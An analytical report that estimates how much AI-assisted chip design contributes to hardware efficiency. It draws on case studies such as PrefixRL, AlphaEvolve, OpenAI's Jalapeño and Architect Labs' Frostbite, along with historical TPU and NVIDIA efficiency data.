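Huawei's latest phone chip shows how much voltage can matter. Its engineers folded circuits into two stacked layers of silicon, which shortened the wires on typical folded paths by about 20 percent and made room for more transistors. In the part of the chip that runs AI models, they replaced one large core and two small ones with four large cores. With more circuits sharing the work, each could run more slowly, and the supply voltage fell from 0.85 to 0.55 volts. Tingbo He reports that this part does the same work as its predecessor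 with 66 percent less power.

With the formula, we can split that figure into the part due to voltage and the part due to everything else. The lower voltage reduced V² to 0.42 of its old value, and the power fell to 0.34. If nearly all of the power is switching power, the other changes, including shorter wires, contributed a factor of 0.81, since 0.42 × 0.81 is 0.34. The voltage alone would therefore have saved 58 percent, and the other changes alone 19 percent. These figures come from Huawei's measurements of its own product, and the gain came from a new way of building chips, not from AI placement. An AI system that found room for this kind of trade early in a design would be far more useful than one that shortens wires at the end.

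### Waiting for memory

A faster circuit can also fail to speed up a chip's work if the chip is waiting for data from memory. A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory at each step. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) identifies memory and latency as the main bottlenecks in running language models, and calls the industry's emphasis on arithmetic a mismatch for generating tokens. The review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise focuses on moving less data rather than computing faster.

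If fetching the parameters takes 10 milliseconds per step, the arithmetic takes 2, and the chip does both at once, the step takes 10 milliseconds. A 3 percent faster clock shortens the arithmetic to 1.94 milliseconds, but the step still takes 10. Even if the arithmetic took no time, the user would not get the answer any sooner.

Energy savings shrink but don't vanish. A circuit with less capacitance still uses less power whenever it switches, but logic accounts for a smaller share of the total. According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, reading one 16-bit number from external memory takes about 80 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), enough for more than 500 16-bit arithmetic operations. If waiting for memory reduces the logic's share of power from 60 to 30 percent, the 0.9 percent saving from shorter wires becomes 0.5 percent. Better circuits help more in training, which usually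 does many more operations with each number it fetches.

A multiplier for a chip design therefore applies to a particular kind of work. A company that quotes a single figure for a new chip has either averaged over several kinds of work or chosen one kind.

### Smaller adders

Companies have reported larger percentage improvements for arithmetic circuits than for wires, but in much smaller components. An early example is PrefixRL, which researchers at the chip company NVIDIA used to design adders. To add two binary numbers, an adder has to work out which digits produce a carry. Passing the carries along one digit at a time takes few gates but is slow. A branching network combines them faster but needs more gates, and there are far too many possible networks to try them all.

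Like AlphaChip, PrefixRL uses reinforcement learning. It builds a network by adding or removing one node at a time. After each change, a synthesis tool turns the network into gates, and the reward is the improvement in the circuit's area and delay. Synthesis takes about 35 seconds per attempt for a 64-bit adder, and training for that size took more than 32,000 GPU-hours, according to NVIDIA's *Designing Arithmetic Circuits with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. This extra computation let PrefixRL learn from the synthesised circuit, whereas AlphaChip learned from a rough estimate.

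*PrefixRL* (2022) reports adders that, for the same delay, take up to 16 percent less area than earlier designs at 32 bits and up to 30 percent less at 64 bits. The best 64-bit adder was 25 percent smaller than one produced by a commercial tool. NVIDIA says its Hopper generation of GPUs contains nearly 13,000 copies of AI-designed circuits.

The circuits take up a very small part of the chip. NVIDIA gives the area of one of the adders as 31.4 square micrometres. If all 13,000 circuits were that size, they would cover 0.41 square millimetres. If that is 25 percent less than they would otherwise have covered, the saving is 0.14 square millimetres on a chip of about 814, or 0.02 percent. Some of the circuits may be larger, and adders may be busier than the average part of the chip, which would raise their share of the power. But even if their share were ten times as large, the saving would be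 0.2 percent. NVIDIA hasn't published a figure for the saving across the whole chip.

Later methods improved on these adders. *Scalable and Effective Arithmetic Tree Generation for Adder and Multiplier Designs* reports adders up to 26 percent faster and up to 30 percent smaller than PrefixRL's, found in a few hours of search. However, the share rule limits how much such progress can improve a whole chip. If a type of circuit uses 1 percent of a chip's power, eliminating that use entirely would give a multiplier of only 1.01.

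### AlphaEvolve and the TPU's matrix units

The matrix units are a better target because AI chips do most of their arithmetic there. NVIDIA's H100, a Hopper chip, does up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second and is rated at 700 watts, which works out to about 0.7 picojoules per operation for the whole chip. Ho and colleagues estimate that the arithmetic itself uses about 0.15 picojoules, or roughly a fifth. If AI cut the energy of every arithmetic circuit by 10 percent, the chip would use about 2 percent less energy. A 10 percent cut in the circuits' area, the kind of gain OpenAI has reported, would save as much only if power fell in proportion to area.

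In Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve, Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score them, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. In May 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve had rewritten an arithmetic circuit for matrix multiplication in Verilog, a language for RTL. The new version left out some unnecessary bits, and Google integrated it into an upcoming TPU after checking that it still worked correctly.

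Google did not publish how much area or power the rewrite saved. Its synthesis tools independently found the same improvement, so the rewrite probably added little or nothing to the finished chip compared with what Google's normal design process would have produced. But it showed that a language model could find a valid saving in a circuit that engineers had already heavily optimised.

A year later AlphaEvolve's role had grown. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes it as "a regular tool" for optimising the next generation of TPUs. In the same post Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, says it proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the silicon. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) repeated this in July. Neither post gives the size of the improvement or makes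 clear whether this is the circuit from 2025. Regular use is good evidence that Google's engineers find the tool worth their time, but we can't use it to estimate how much the tool multiplies computing power.

Google does report the size of some of AlphaEvolve's software gains. AlphaEvolve sped up an important routine in Gemini's training by 23 percent, which cut total training time by 1 percent and illustrates the share rule. Google DeepMind reports that AlphaEvolve also found a better way to assign jobs to machines, which has recovered an average of 0.7 percent of Google's computing resources worldwide. That is a multiplier of about 1.007 without any new chips, which is more than most of the estimates above for 6.2 percent less wire.

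## How much of a new chip's gain is due to AI

When a company reports that its new chip does 1.7 times as much work per watt as a rival's, the figure reflects every difference between the two chips. Memory, manufacturing process, software and purpose all contribute, and so may AI. To find AI's own multiplier, the chip has to be compared with the one that the same engineers would have finished by the same date without AI:

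AI's multiplier = work per watt of the actual chip ÷ work per watt of the chip without AI's help

Nobody builds a second version of the chip designed without AI, so that version's efficiency is always an estimate. OpenAI's Jalapeño is the best case for making such an estimate, because OpenAI has published a benchmark of the whole chip and figures for the circuits that its models changed.

### Jalapeño against NVIDIA's chips

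Jalapeño is an inference chip, which runs language models after they have been trained. OpenAI's *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) reports that the chip does 1.5 to 1.9 times as much work per watt as NVIDIA's GB200 or GB300. These ratios are for peak throughput, when each system serves enough users at once to process as many tokens per second as it can.

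The figures come from InferenceX, a public benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. OpenAI ran three open models and divided the results by each chip package's power rating: 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300.

| Model | NVIDIA chip | Its tokens per second per kilowatt | Jalapeño's | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
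| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 44,960 | 85,448 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 11,781 | 19,641 | 1.7 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 11,862 | 18,195 | 1.5 |

On DeepSeek R1, one GB300 package processes about 16,500 tokens per second and one Jalapeño about 13,700, so Jalapeño leads per rated watt only because its power rating is half as high. OpenAI reports that Jalapeño's sustained power stayed at or below 550 watts, about a fifth under its rating, but gives no such figure for the NVIDIA chips. The ratios hold if the NVIDIA chips also ran a fifth below their ratings, but Jalapeño's real lead is larger if they ran at full power.

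Package power leaves out the processors, network switches and other equipment around the chips. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, put a system of 128 Jalapeños at roughly 160 kilowatts, including 90 kilowatts for the packages as rated. When they compared systems by the total power a data centre needs to run them, Jalapeño still beat Blackwell, the NVIDIA generation that includes both rivals, in almost all scenarios.

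In the table, every chip generates one token at a time. Many operators use a faster method, multi-token prediction, in which a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. When OpenAI compared Jalapeño without this method to a GB300 with it, Jalapeño's lead on DeepSeek R1 shrank from about 1.7x to about 1.5x, according to ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), an account of OpenAI's conference talk. Jalapeño should be able to use the method too, so this comparison puts it at a disadvantage.

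OpenAI also published much larger ratios. On GPT-OSS, Jalapeño had 54 times the GB200's throughput per kilowatt when both served each user at the fastest pace the GB200 could reach. The GB200 can serve very few users at once at that pace, so its throughput drops sharply. This ratio matters to a customer who will pay for speed, but the peak ratio of 1.9 is a better guide to how much total work a data centre gets from its electricity.

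Shan and colleagues caution that OpenAI supplied all the numbers, although they watched benchmark runs in its lab and confirmed that the models answered a mathematics test as accurately as on NVIDIA's chips. They add that single requests of this length are easier to tune for than the long sessions of AI agents, which they had not yet seen Jalapeño run. Still, Jalapeño's lead of 1.5 to 1.9 times over Blackwell seems solid enough to be worth explaining.

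### From one multiplier to the whole chip

The largest gain that OpenAI has reported from AI's work on Jalapeño is 56 percent, for a multiplier that uses BF16, a 16-bit number format. According to ServeTheHome, the figure comes from a slide that listed gains in power, performance and area over a human baseline. The figure combines several quantities, so the multiplier wasn't necessarily 56 percent smaller or 56 percent lower in energy use. ServeTheHome doesn't give the formula for combining them.

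Multiplying area by delay gives a result close to OpenAI's figure. The rewritten multiplier mentioned earlier had about 15 percent less area and half the delay, so the product fell to 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.425 of its old value, a reduction of 57.5 percent. OpenAI may have calculated its figure this way, but this is a guess, and the two multipliers may not be the same circuit.

The whole matrix unit shrank by only 10 percent, which fits well with a 15 percent saving in multipliers. 凤凰网 reports that the models also made an adder about 15 percent smaller without slowing it down. If multipliers and adders with these savings filled two-thirds of the matrix unit, the unit would shrink by 10 percent. If the multipliers had shrunk by 56 percent, they could have filled no more than 18 percent of the unit.

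The figures for the vector unit are less consistent. Shan and colleagues reported in August that AI had reduced its area by 8 percent, while OpenAI's estimate in November was 13 percent. OpenAI also told Shan and colleagues that the AI-assisted blocks improved on the originals in speed and power, but did not specify the test conditions. Tests on the manufactured chips have since confirmed the changes, according to 凤凰网.

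Estimating the value for the whole chip takes an assumption about how much of it these units fill. Suppose that without AI the matrix units would have taken up 30 percent of the chip and the vector units 10 percent. The area saved is then

0.30 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.13 = 0.043

or 4.3 percent of the chip. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom and OpenAI unveil custom-built Jalapeño inference processor* estimates from a photograph that the main piece of silicon measures about 840 square millimetres, so the saving would be about 36.

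One way smaller circuits may raise work per watt is by using less energy. If arithmetic takes a fifth of Jalapeño's energy, as in the H100, and its power fell in proportion to circuit area, work per watt would be multiplied by about 1.02.

The other way is to fill the freed area with more arithmetic units. Jalapeño's silicon is already close to 858 square millimetres, the most that a lithography machine can print in one exposure, so the engineers could hardly make it bigger. OpenAI says that the AI-optimised circuits let the team fit more performance into the chip on schedule. In the example, the matrix and vector units would have filled 40 percent of the chip but now need only 35.7 percent, so the original space holds 12 percent more of them. If throughput also rose by 12 percent and the power rating stayed at 700 watts, the multiplier would be 1.12. That is a high estimate, because the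 extra units do nothing while the chip waits for memory, but it is possible, since the chip was running well below its rated power.

Efficiency gains multiply, so the fairest way to divide them among their causes is to measure each one in doublings. A 1.7-fold gain is 0.77 of a doubling, and a 1.02-fold gain is 0.029 of a doubling, or 4 percent as much.

| Use of the smaller circuits | AI's multiplier | Multiplier from everything else | AI's share of the doublings in 1.7 |
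|---|---|---|---|
| Less energy for arithmetic | 1.02 | 1.67 | 4% |
| More arithmetic units | 1.12 | 1.52 | 21% |

Both rows depend on assumed shares of the chip, and neither includes any gain from higher clock speeds. Even so, the assumptions would have to be very different for the AI-designed circuits to be the main reason for Jalapeño's lead.

### Newer memory, a newer process and a narrower purpose

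Jalapeño uses HBM4, the latest generation of the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip, while the Blackwell chips use the previous one. Jalapeño can read 15.4 trillion bytes per second, more than any accelerator shipping with the older memory, and Shan and colleagues rank it first in memory bandwidth per watt. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can generate tokens.

TSMC makes Jalapeño on a version of its 3-nanometre process, which is newer than the one it uses for Blackwell. Shan and colleagues therefore consider Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation, the fairer comparison. Rubin has the same kind of memory, and its compute silicon is similar in size and made on the same process.

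The specifications of the two chips allow a rough comparison with memory and process held equal. Jalapeño is rated at 13.4 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second and 700 watts, or 19.1 trillion operations per joule. Each of Rubin's compute dies is rated at 17.5 quadrillion operations per second and 900 to 1,150 watts, depending on the configuration, or 15.2 to 19.4 trillion per joule. Jalapeño's peak arithmetic is therefore between 2 percent less and 26 percent more efficient than Rubin's. The AI-designed circuits should help most with peak arithmetic, but Jalapeño's advantage there over an up-to-date rival is modest or absent.

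Jalapeño may have a larger lead in useful work than in peak arithmetic. Shan and colleagues found that it produced more output per megawatt than Rubin did in its best published results, even though Rubin used multi-token prediction and Jalapeño did not. NVIDIA and its partner CoreWeave published the Rubin results in July, when Rubin's software was still immature, so the gap may not last.

If the lead over Rubin lasts, the architecture is the most likely explanation. TechInsights' *OpenAI Jalapeño* points to several choices that reduce the movement of data. The matrix unit keeps a model's parameters in place while other data streams past them, an approach Google's TPUs also use. Each group of cores has its own slice of memory nearby, so its data doesn't have to cross the whole chip. Jalapeño also doesn't have to be good at training. Shan and colleagues believe that the simpler memory system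 and on-chip network save a great deal of power compared with NVIDIA's and Google's chips. OpenAI credits its models with exploring implementations and optimising circuits, but not with choosing this architecture.

Shan and colleagues put Rubin's performance per megawatt at 5.4 times the GB200's, which also shows how much a chip can gain in one generation. This figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 1.9, because it uses GB200 results from 2025, while OpenAI used NVIDIA's best results as of July 2026, after more software improvements. Still, it means that a large lead over Blackwell isn't evidence of an unusual design method. NVIDIA isn't a baseline without AI either, because its Hopper chips contain thousands of AI-designed circuits.

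Routine corrections can improve a chip more than the circuit savings do. Jalapeño's benchmark results come from the first version of the silicon, A0. Shan and colleagues report that a revised version, B0, does about 25 percent more work per watt. AI may have helped with the revision too, but companies revised their chips after testing long before they had language models.

### AI's work on the software

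AI may have contributed more to Jalapeño's benchmark results through software than through circuit design. A chip runs a model using kernels, small programs that each carry out one step, such as multiplying two matrices. Someone has to write them from scratch for a new chip. OpenAI's engineers used its coding agent, Codex, to bring the three open models to high performance within two months. None of the three was in the original production plan.

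For certain parts of GPT-OSS, AI-written kernels ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as the versions human experts had written for Jalapeño. As with circuits, the overall gain depends on how large a share the improved parts make up. If those parts took half of the running time and became 1.65 times as fast, the whole model would run 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1.65) = 1.25 times as fast. This gain is larger than either estimate for the circuits, but the one-half share is an assumption, and the experts might have closed some of the gap with more time.

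This gain counts as software efficiency in the formula for effective compute, even when it shows up in a chip benchmark. An AI system that writes faster kernels for Jalapeño can also write them for NVIDIA's chips. Doing so would shrink Jalapeño's lead but raise effective compute across all these chips. Software and hardware gains are hard to separate here because OpenAI designed Jalapeño to be easy for AI to program. If models make better use of it than of other chips, part of the software gain depends on the hardware.

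Results on such new software also change quickly. Shan and colleagues saw throughput more than double at some settings in less than two weeks with no change to the silicon, partly because OpenAI's team had learned to spread a model over 32 chips instead of eight.

### What the engineers would have found later

The multipliers of 1.02 and 1.12 include the full gain from AI's circuit changes, which is right only if the engineers wouldn't have made the same changes themselves. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in a podcast that OpenAI (2025) released a month before Jalapeño's tape-out that the models had achieved "massive area reductions" in components that people had already optimised. But he didn't think any of the changes were beyond human designers. He said that OpenAI's experts would usually look at a change and say that it "was on my list", behind some 20 other things, and would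 have taken another month to reach.

So what would have happened without AI depends on whether the deadline could move. If it couldn't, the chip would have gone to the factory without the AI's changes, and AI deserves full credit for them. OpenAI seems to have been in this position. Brockman recalled that, as a deadline with Broadcom approached, the team had to choose between studying the models' changes and letting the models continue until time ran out, and it let them continue.

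If the deadline could have moved, the engineers would have produced much the same circuits without AI a month later, so AI saved them a month. Assuming, as before, that chips double in efficiency every two years, a month of progress multiplies efficiency by 2^(1/24), or about 1.03. The improvement in the circuits and the month saved are two ways to measure the same contribution from AI, so multiplying them together would count it twice.

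In either case the advantage is temporary, because by the next chip, engineers without AI would have worked further down their list and found many of the same savings.

Brockman's remark is more than a year old, and 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI began the work in early 2025 with GPT-4o, a model far weaker than today's. Jeff Dean's description of a TPU circuit found by AlphaEvolve as "counterintuitive" suggests that newer models may find circuits that no engineer had thought of. For Jalapeño, though, the best evidence is that AI mostly helped people do sooner what they already knew how to do.

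### When the nine months began

OpenAI says that the Jalapeño chip took nine months to design and that AI helped make this possible. When it announced the chip, OpenAI (2026) called this probably the fastest development ever of an advanced high-performance chip of its kind. However, accounts of the project's length use different starting points. The durations below all end at tape-out, which was in November 2025 according to Shan and colleagues.

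| Account | Starting point | Time to tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announcement | "Initial design" | 9 months |
| ServeTheHome, from OpenAI's talk | First RTL code | About 9 months |
| ServeTheHome, from OpenAI's timeline | Architecture concept, late 2024 | About a year |
| Shan and colleagues | First hiring for the team, mid-2024 | About 16 months |
| OpenAI, podcast | Start of design work with Broadcom, about April 2024 | About 19 months |

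The last row comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in October 2025 that the two companies had been designing the chip for about 18 months. These accounts are consistent, because work on the architecture comes before the RTL, and "initial design" in OpenAI's announcement evidently excludes much of that work.

How remarkable the schedule looks depends largely on the starting point. Tom's Hardware gives 18 to 24 months as the usual time to design such a chip from scratch. Nine months is half of 18, which fits the claim that OpenAI halved the typical timeline. But a design "from scratch" ought to include the architecture. Jalapeño took 16 months from the first hiring, only 2 to 8 months faster than usual, and 19 months from the start of work with Broadcom, which is within the normal range. Either is still quick for a company's first chip, designed by a newly hired team.

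AI also wasn't the only reason for the speed. Tom's Hardware notes that Broadcom shortens the work by reusing much of its logic across the chips it develops for different customers. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reports that OpenAI did the core design while Broadcom contributed specific expertise. OpenAI's announcement credits OpenAI's own models, along with Broadcom's experience and close cooperation between hardware and software engineers. Shan and colleagues take the schedule as proof that AI speeds up chip design, but they also mention heavy spending, pragmatic decisions and a very strong team.

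The best evidence for AI's part is ServeTheHome's report from the conference talk that major design changes went in right up to the day the RTL was frozen. Late changes are usually risky because engineers have to check again that everything works and fits. OpenAI says AI shortened the cycle of designing, measuring and verifying, which would make late changes safer. No account gives the number of months saved. If AI saved several, its effect on the schedule was probably worth more than its effect on the circuits.

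The nine months also end before the chip is finished. OpenAI plans to begin deployment by the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most production in late 2027.

### Frostbite, a processor designed mostly by AI

Jalapeño's efficiency has been measured on physical chips, but AI did only part of the design. AI agents did most of the design of Frostbite, a processor core that the startup Architect Labs announced in November 2026, but all of its efficiency figures come from simulation.

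Architect Labs' *Introducing Frostbite* (2026) describes how the agents developed the instruction set, compiler, circuits and final layout. They based the design on interaction nets, an idea from 1990 in which a program is a graph that runs by rewriting pairs of connected nodes. Each rewrite affects only a small part of the graph, so many can happen at once without interfering. For example, a program that places five queens on a small chessboard needs 3,183 rewrites, but the longest chain that must happen in order is 262, so about 12 rewrites can run at once on average. A conventional processor uses chip area and energy to detect which instructions are independent, and Frostbite can avoid much of that work.

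The agents began with research papers and simple Python models and wrote a 141-page specification. The team deleted it after learning from the first RTL that many of its numbers were badly wrong. Groups of agents then proposed changes in parallel and tested them on a fast software model of the chip, TechSpot reports. One result was a feature nobody had asked for, in which idle parts of the processor take work from busy neighbours and switch off when there is none to take.

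Across 25 test programs, Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per watt as a conventional core. On the ten programs that the agents used for tuning, the figure was 6.02, and on the 15 that Architect Labs held back until the end, it was 3.83. The overall figure is a geometric mean, which suits ratios because it averages doublings:

(6.02¹⁰ × 3.83¹⁵)^(1/25) = 4.59

The 3.83 figure is the better estimate for new programs, since the agents can't have tuned the design for the held-back programs. Measured in doublings, about three-quarters of the gain carried over to them. Tuning may not explain all of the shortfall, because the two sets contain different mixes of programs. Three of the ten tuning programs were highly parallel, the kind that should suit Frostbite best, compared with three of the 15 held back. Architect Labs deserves credit for holding programs back, which most announcements of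 AI-designed hardware don't mention.

The baseline is harder to judge. Architect Labs calls it a modern superscalar processor, meaning one that can start several instructions per clock tick. TechSpot describes it as a simple core that runs instructions in order, like the small ones that handle background tasks in phones. Such a core may still be hard to beat in work per watt, since phone makers use it to save power. TechSpot reports that Architect Labs won't name the core for legal reasons, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. Some of the test programs were also 64 times smaller than in the standard benchmark they came from, which may favour a design that relies on small local memories.

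Even if a manufactured Frostbite achieved 3.83, that wouldn't be AI's multiplier as defined above. People had already invented interaction nets and Vine, the programming language that Frostbite uses, and a human team that built a processor around them might have achieved a similar gain. But no such team had produced this processor. Software for ordinary processors won't run on Frostbite, so a company would have had to pay for years of engineering on a design with few immediate customers. AI could contribute more by making such attempts cheap than it does by trimming circuits in a design that people have already chosen.

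Architect Labs expects similar architectural changes in AI accelerators, but its result for Frostbite doesn't transfer to them directly. Much of Frostbite's advantage comes from making independent work visible to the hardware. In an AI chip that work is already visible, because a matrix multiplication consists of many separate multiplications that the chip can do at once.

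## How much past hardware progress came from design

AI that designs chips can speed up only the part of hardware progress that comes from design. The rest comes from better transistors, memory and packaging.

Suppose chips become 1.4 times as efficient every year, and design accounts for half of the doublings. Design then contributes a factor of 1.183 a year, and everything else contributes another 1.183. If AI doubles the pace of design, the yearly factor rises to 1.183 × 1.183 × 1.183, or 1.66. If design accounts for only a tenth of the doublings, the same AI raises the yearly factor from 1.40 to 1.45. After ten years, chips would be 156 times as efficient as today's if design's share is half and about 40 times if it is a tenth, compared with 29 times without AI.

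Design here means whatever engineers can improve using the transistors, memory and packaging they already have. It includes the architecture, the circuits, the layout and the choice of number format.

### Five generations of Google's TPUs

Google's chips provide one of the best long records. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) compares the five TPUs that Google built for training. Trillium isn't among them because Google aimed it at inference.

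| Chip | Year | Peak 16-bit operations (trillions per second) | Memory bandwidth (GB per second) | Relative performance per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v2 | 2017 | 46 | 700 | 1 |
| TPU v3 | 2018 | 123 | 900 | 1.8 |
| TPU v4 | 2021 | 275 | 1,200 | 4.9 |
| TPU v5p | 2023 | 459 | 2,765 | 5.2 |
| Ironwood | 2025 | 2,307 | 7,300 | 29.3 |

The last column shows the peak speed of a pod, a supercomputer made of many TPUs, divided by its rated power. This ratio rose 29.3-fold in eight years, or about 1.53-fold a year.

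Part of that 29.3-fold rise comes from a change in number format. Ironwood's speed is counted in 8-bit operations and TPU v2's in 16-bit ones, and Ironwood does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as 16-bit. If both chips are measured in 16-bit operations, the gain is 14.7-fold, or 1.40-fold a year. Peak speed per chip rose 100-fold with the change of format and 50-fold without it.

The lower rate agrees with Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which covers leading GPUs and TPUs at 16 bits. It is also almost exactly the doubling every two years assumed in the earlier examples. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) finds a faster rate of 55 percent a year for NVIDIA's top GPUs from 2007 to 2025. But NVIDIA's chips had no 16-bit circuits before 2016, so Del Sozzo and colleagues use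 32-bit speeds for the earlier ones, and their rate therefore includes the change from 32 to 16 bits.

Progress was also uneven. From TPU v4 to v5p, performance per watt rose by only 6 percent in two years, although AlphaChip had placed 15 of the v5p's blocks. The v5p had more than twice the v4's memory bandwidth, but that gain isn't included in performance per watt based on peak arithmetic. Performance per watt rose by an average of 1.32-fold a year up to 2023, and Ironwood alone raised that average to 1.53-fold.

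No chip runs at its peak all the time, so a measure based on real use would be better. Google's carbon accounting comes close because it divides emissions by the operations the chips performed. Without credit for clean energy purchases, the electricity for 10¹⁸ operations caused 793 grams of emissions on TPU v4 and 195 on Ironwood, which implies that Ironwood did 4.1 times as much work per joule. That gain is between the factors implied by the chips' peak figures, which are 3.0 without the change of format and 6.0 with it.

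### Splitting the TPU gain

As with Jalapeño's lead, each source's share of the gain is its share of the doublings, which logarithms give directly:

share = log(factor from one source) ÷ log(total factor)

With base-2 logarithms, the 29.3-fold gain comes to 4.87 doublings, and the switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic accounts for exactly one of them.

Estimating the part due to the manufacturing process requires an outside source. TPU v2 used a 16-nanometre process. *Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, estimates that transistors at either 5 or 3 nanometres need a third as much power as at 16. Jouppi and colleagues don't name Ironwood's process, but the estimate is the same whichever of the two Google used.

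| Source | Factor | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit numbers | 2.0 | 1.00 | 21% |
| Manufacturing process | 3.0 | 1.58 | 33% |
| Everything else | 4.9 | 2.29 | 47% |
| Total | 29.3 | 4.87 | 100% |

(The shares add up to 101 because of rounding.)

"Everything else" includes better memory, packaging, power delivery and cooling as well as architecture and circuits, so 47 percent is a generous estimate of what design contributed apart from number formats. The 47 percent also depends on the estimate for the process. If newer transistors saved a factor of five instead of three, the remainder would shrink to a factor of 2.9, or 32 percent of the doublings. Counting the shorter number format as design would instead raise design's share from 47 to 67 percent. The TPU record is therefore consistent with a design share of about a third to two-thirds.

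Little of the remainder came from new architectural ideas. Jouppi and colleagues write that their diagram of TPU v2's two cores still holds for every training TPU through Ironwood, and that the chips evolved mainly by using more and larger units. From TPU v2 to v5p, for example, peak speed rose tenfold because the chip had four times as many multipliers and ran them 2.5 times as fast. Fitting more, larger and faster units into a limited power budget still takes a great deal of engineering, and AI tools now help with that kind of work.

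Only part of the larger speedups in the TPU record came from better efficiency. Ironwood is 100 times as fast as TPU v2 partly because each chip draws about 3.4 times as much power. An Ironwood pod is 3,600 times as fast as a TPU v2 pod because it also has 36 times as many chips.

### Dally's breakdown of NVIDIA's gains

Dally (2024), NVIDIA's chief scientist, gives design much more of the credit. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* divides a 5,000-fold rise in the peak inference speed of a single NVIDIA chip among five sources. An earlier version, NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), covers a 1,000-fold rise over ten years and ends one chip generation earlier.

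| Source | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to B200 | Share of doublings to B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16 | 32 | 41% |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | 12.5 | 30% |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5 | 3 | 13% |
| Sparsity | 2 | 2 | 8% |
| Larger chip | – | 2 | 8% |
| Product | 1,000 | 4,800 | 100% |

Complex instructions tell the chip to multiply small matrices instead of single numbers. Sparsity means skipping zeros, which can double the speed of NVIDIA's chips if at least two of every four neighbouring numbers are zero. Together with number formats, these design choices account for 79 percent of the doublings.

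However, the table shows only speed, and the chips also used more power over time. Dally puts the gain in efficiency at 1,250-fold over twelve years, or 1.81-fold a year. If shorter formats helped efficiency as much as speed, the gain without them was 39-fold, or 1.36-fold a year, close to the TPU's 1.40.

Comparing the two versions shows where the latest generation's gain came from. From the H100 to the B200, the product of the factors grew 4.8-fold. Shorter number formats contributed a factor of 2, a second piece of silicon another 2, and the manufacturing process 1.2, while complex instructions and sparsity added nothing. A second piece of silicon does little for operations per joule, so on Dally's figures, the switch to 4-bit numbers was the only design change that still improved efficiency in that generation.

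Epoch AI estimates that number formats and matrix circuits account for a smaller share across chips from many makers, about half of the overall improvement in performance since they were introduced. Compared with ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, matrix circuits are on average about 6 times as fast with a shortened 32-bit format, 11 times with 16-bit numbers and 13 times with 8-bit integers.

A comparison of two growth rates supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI finds that peak 16-bit speed without matrix circuits rose by 36 percent a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that speed with those circuits rose by 62 percent a year for NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs. If the two samples were alike, matrix circuits would account for 37 percent of the doublings in speed, but Epoch AI's sample also includes chips from other makers.

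### The accelerator wall

A well-known study reached a much more pessimistic conclusion about design. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, collected data on accelerators, chips specialised for one kind of work, and asked how much they had improved beyond what their transistors would explain. They call this the chip specialisation return:

specialisation return = total gain ÷ gain expected from the chip's physical properties

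The physical properties include the number of transistors, their speed and energy use, and the chip's power limit. Fuchs and Wentzlaff built a model from the data sheets of 1,612 processors and 1,001 GPUs to estimate what these properties should deliver.

In one striking example, the speed of Bitcoin-mining chips per square millimetre rose 510-fold over about four years. Better transistors explain a factor of 307, which leaves a factor of 1.7 from design, known as the specialisation return. Design therefore contributed about 8 percent of the doublings in speed per square millimetre.

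Other mature uses look similar. Video-decoding chips improved to do up to 34 times as much work per joule, but the best of them had specialisation returns below 1, meaning they improved less than their transistors did. In five video game tests, GPUs rendered 4.7 to 7.5 times as many frames per joule after six years, with returns of only 1.0 to 1.5. Neural networks were the exception, with returns of up to 6 on reconfigurable chips within a few years, because the field was young and designers were still finding better ways to arrange the calculation.

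Fuchs and Wentzlaff differ from Dally partly in how they count extra transistors. When a new process fits more multipliers onto a chip, they count the extra speed as physical progress. Dally's factor of 3 for the process is too small to include all of those multipliers, so he counts much of that speed under formats and instructions.

Jouppi and colleagues reply that TPUs "have hurdled the Accelerator Wall", citing a 3,600-fold growth in pod performance. This is a poor argument because a factor of 36 in that growth comes from adding chips. The gain per chip is a better test, and its result depends on whether silicon or power is the scarce input.

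Per square millimetre of silicon, TPUs look much like Bitcoin chips. *Defying Moore* estimates that moving from 16 to 5 nanometres fits 5.3 times as many circuits into the same area and makes them 2.5 times as fast, a combined factor of 13. At 3 nanometres the combined factor is 23. Ironwood is 50 times as fast as TPU v2 at 16 bits. If it has twice as much silicon (an assumption, though it does have two compute dies), it is 25 times as fast per square millimetre. The specialisation return is then 1.9 if Ironwood uses a 5-nanometre process, or 1.1 if it uses a 3-nanometre one.

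Measured by power, the return is 4.9, which is the remainder in the earlier table. This measure matters more for a data centre that is short of electricity. On this measure TPUs did get past the wall, though some of the gain came from memory and packaging.

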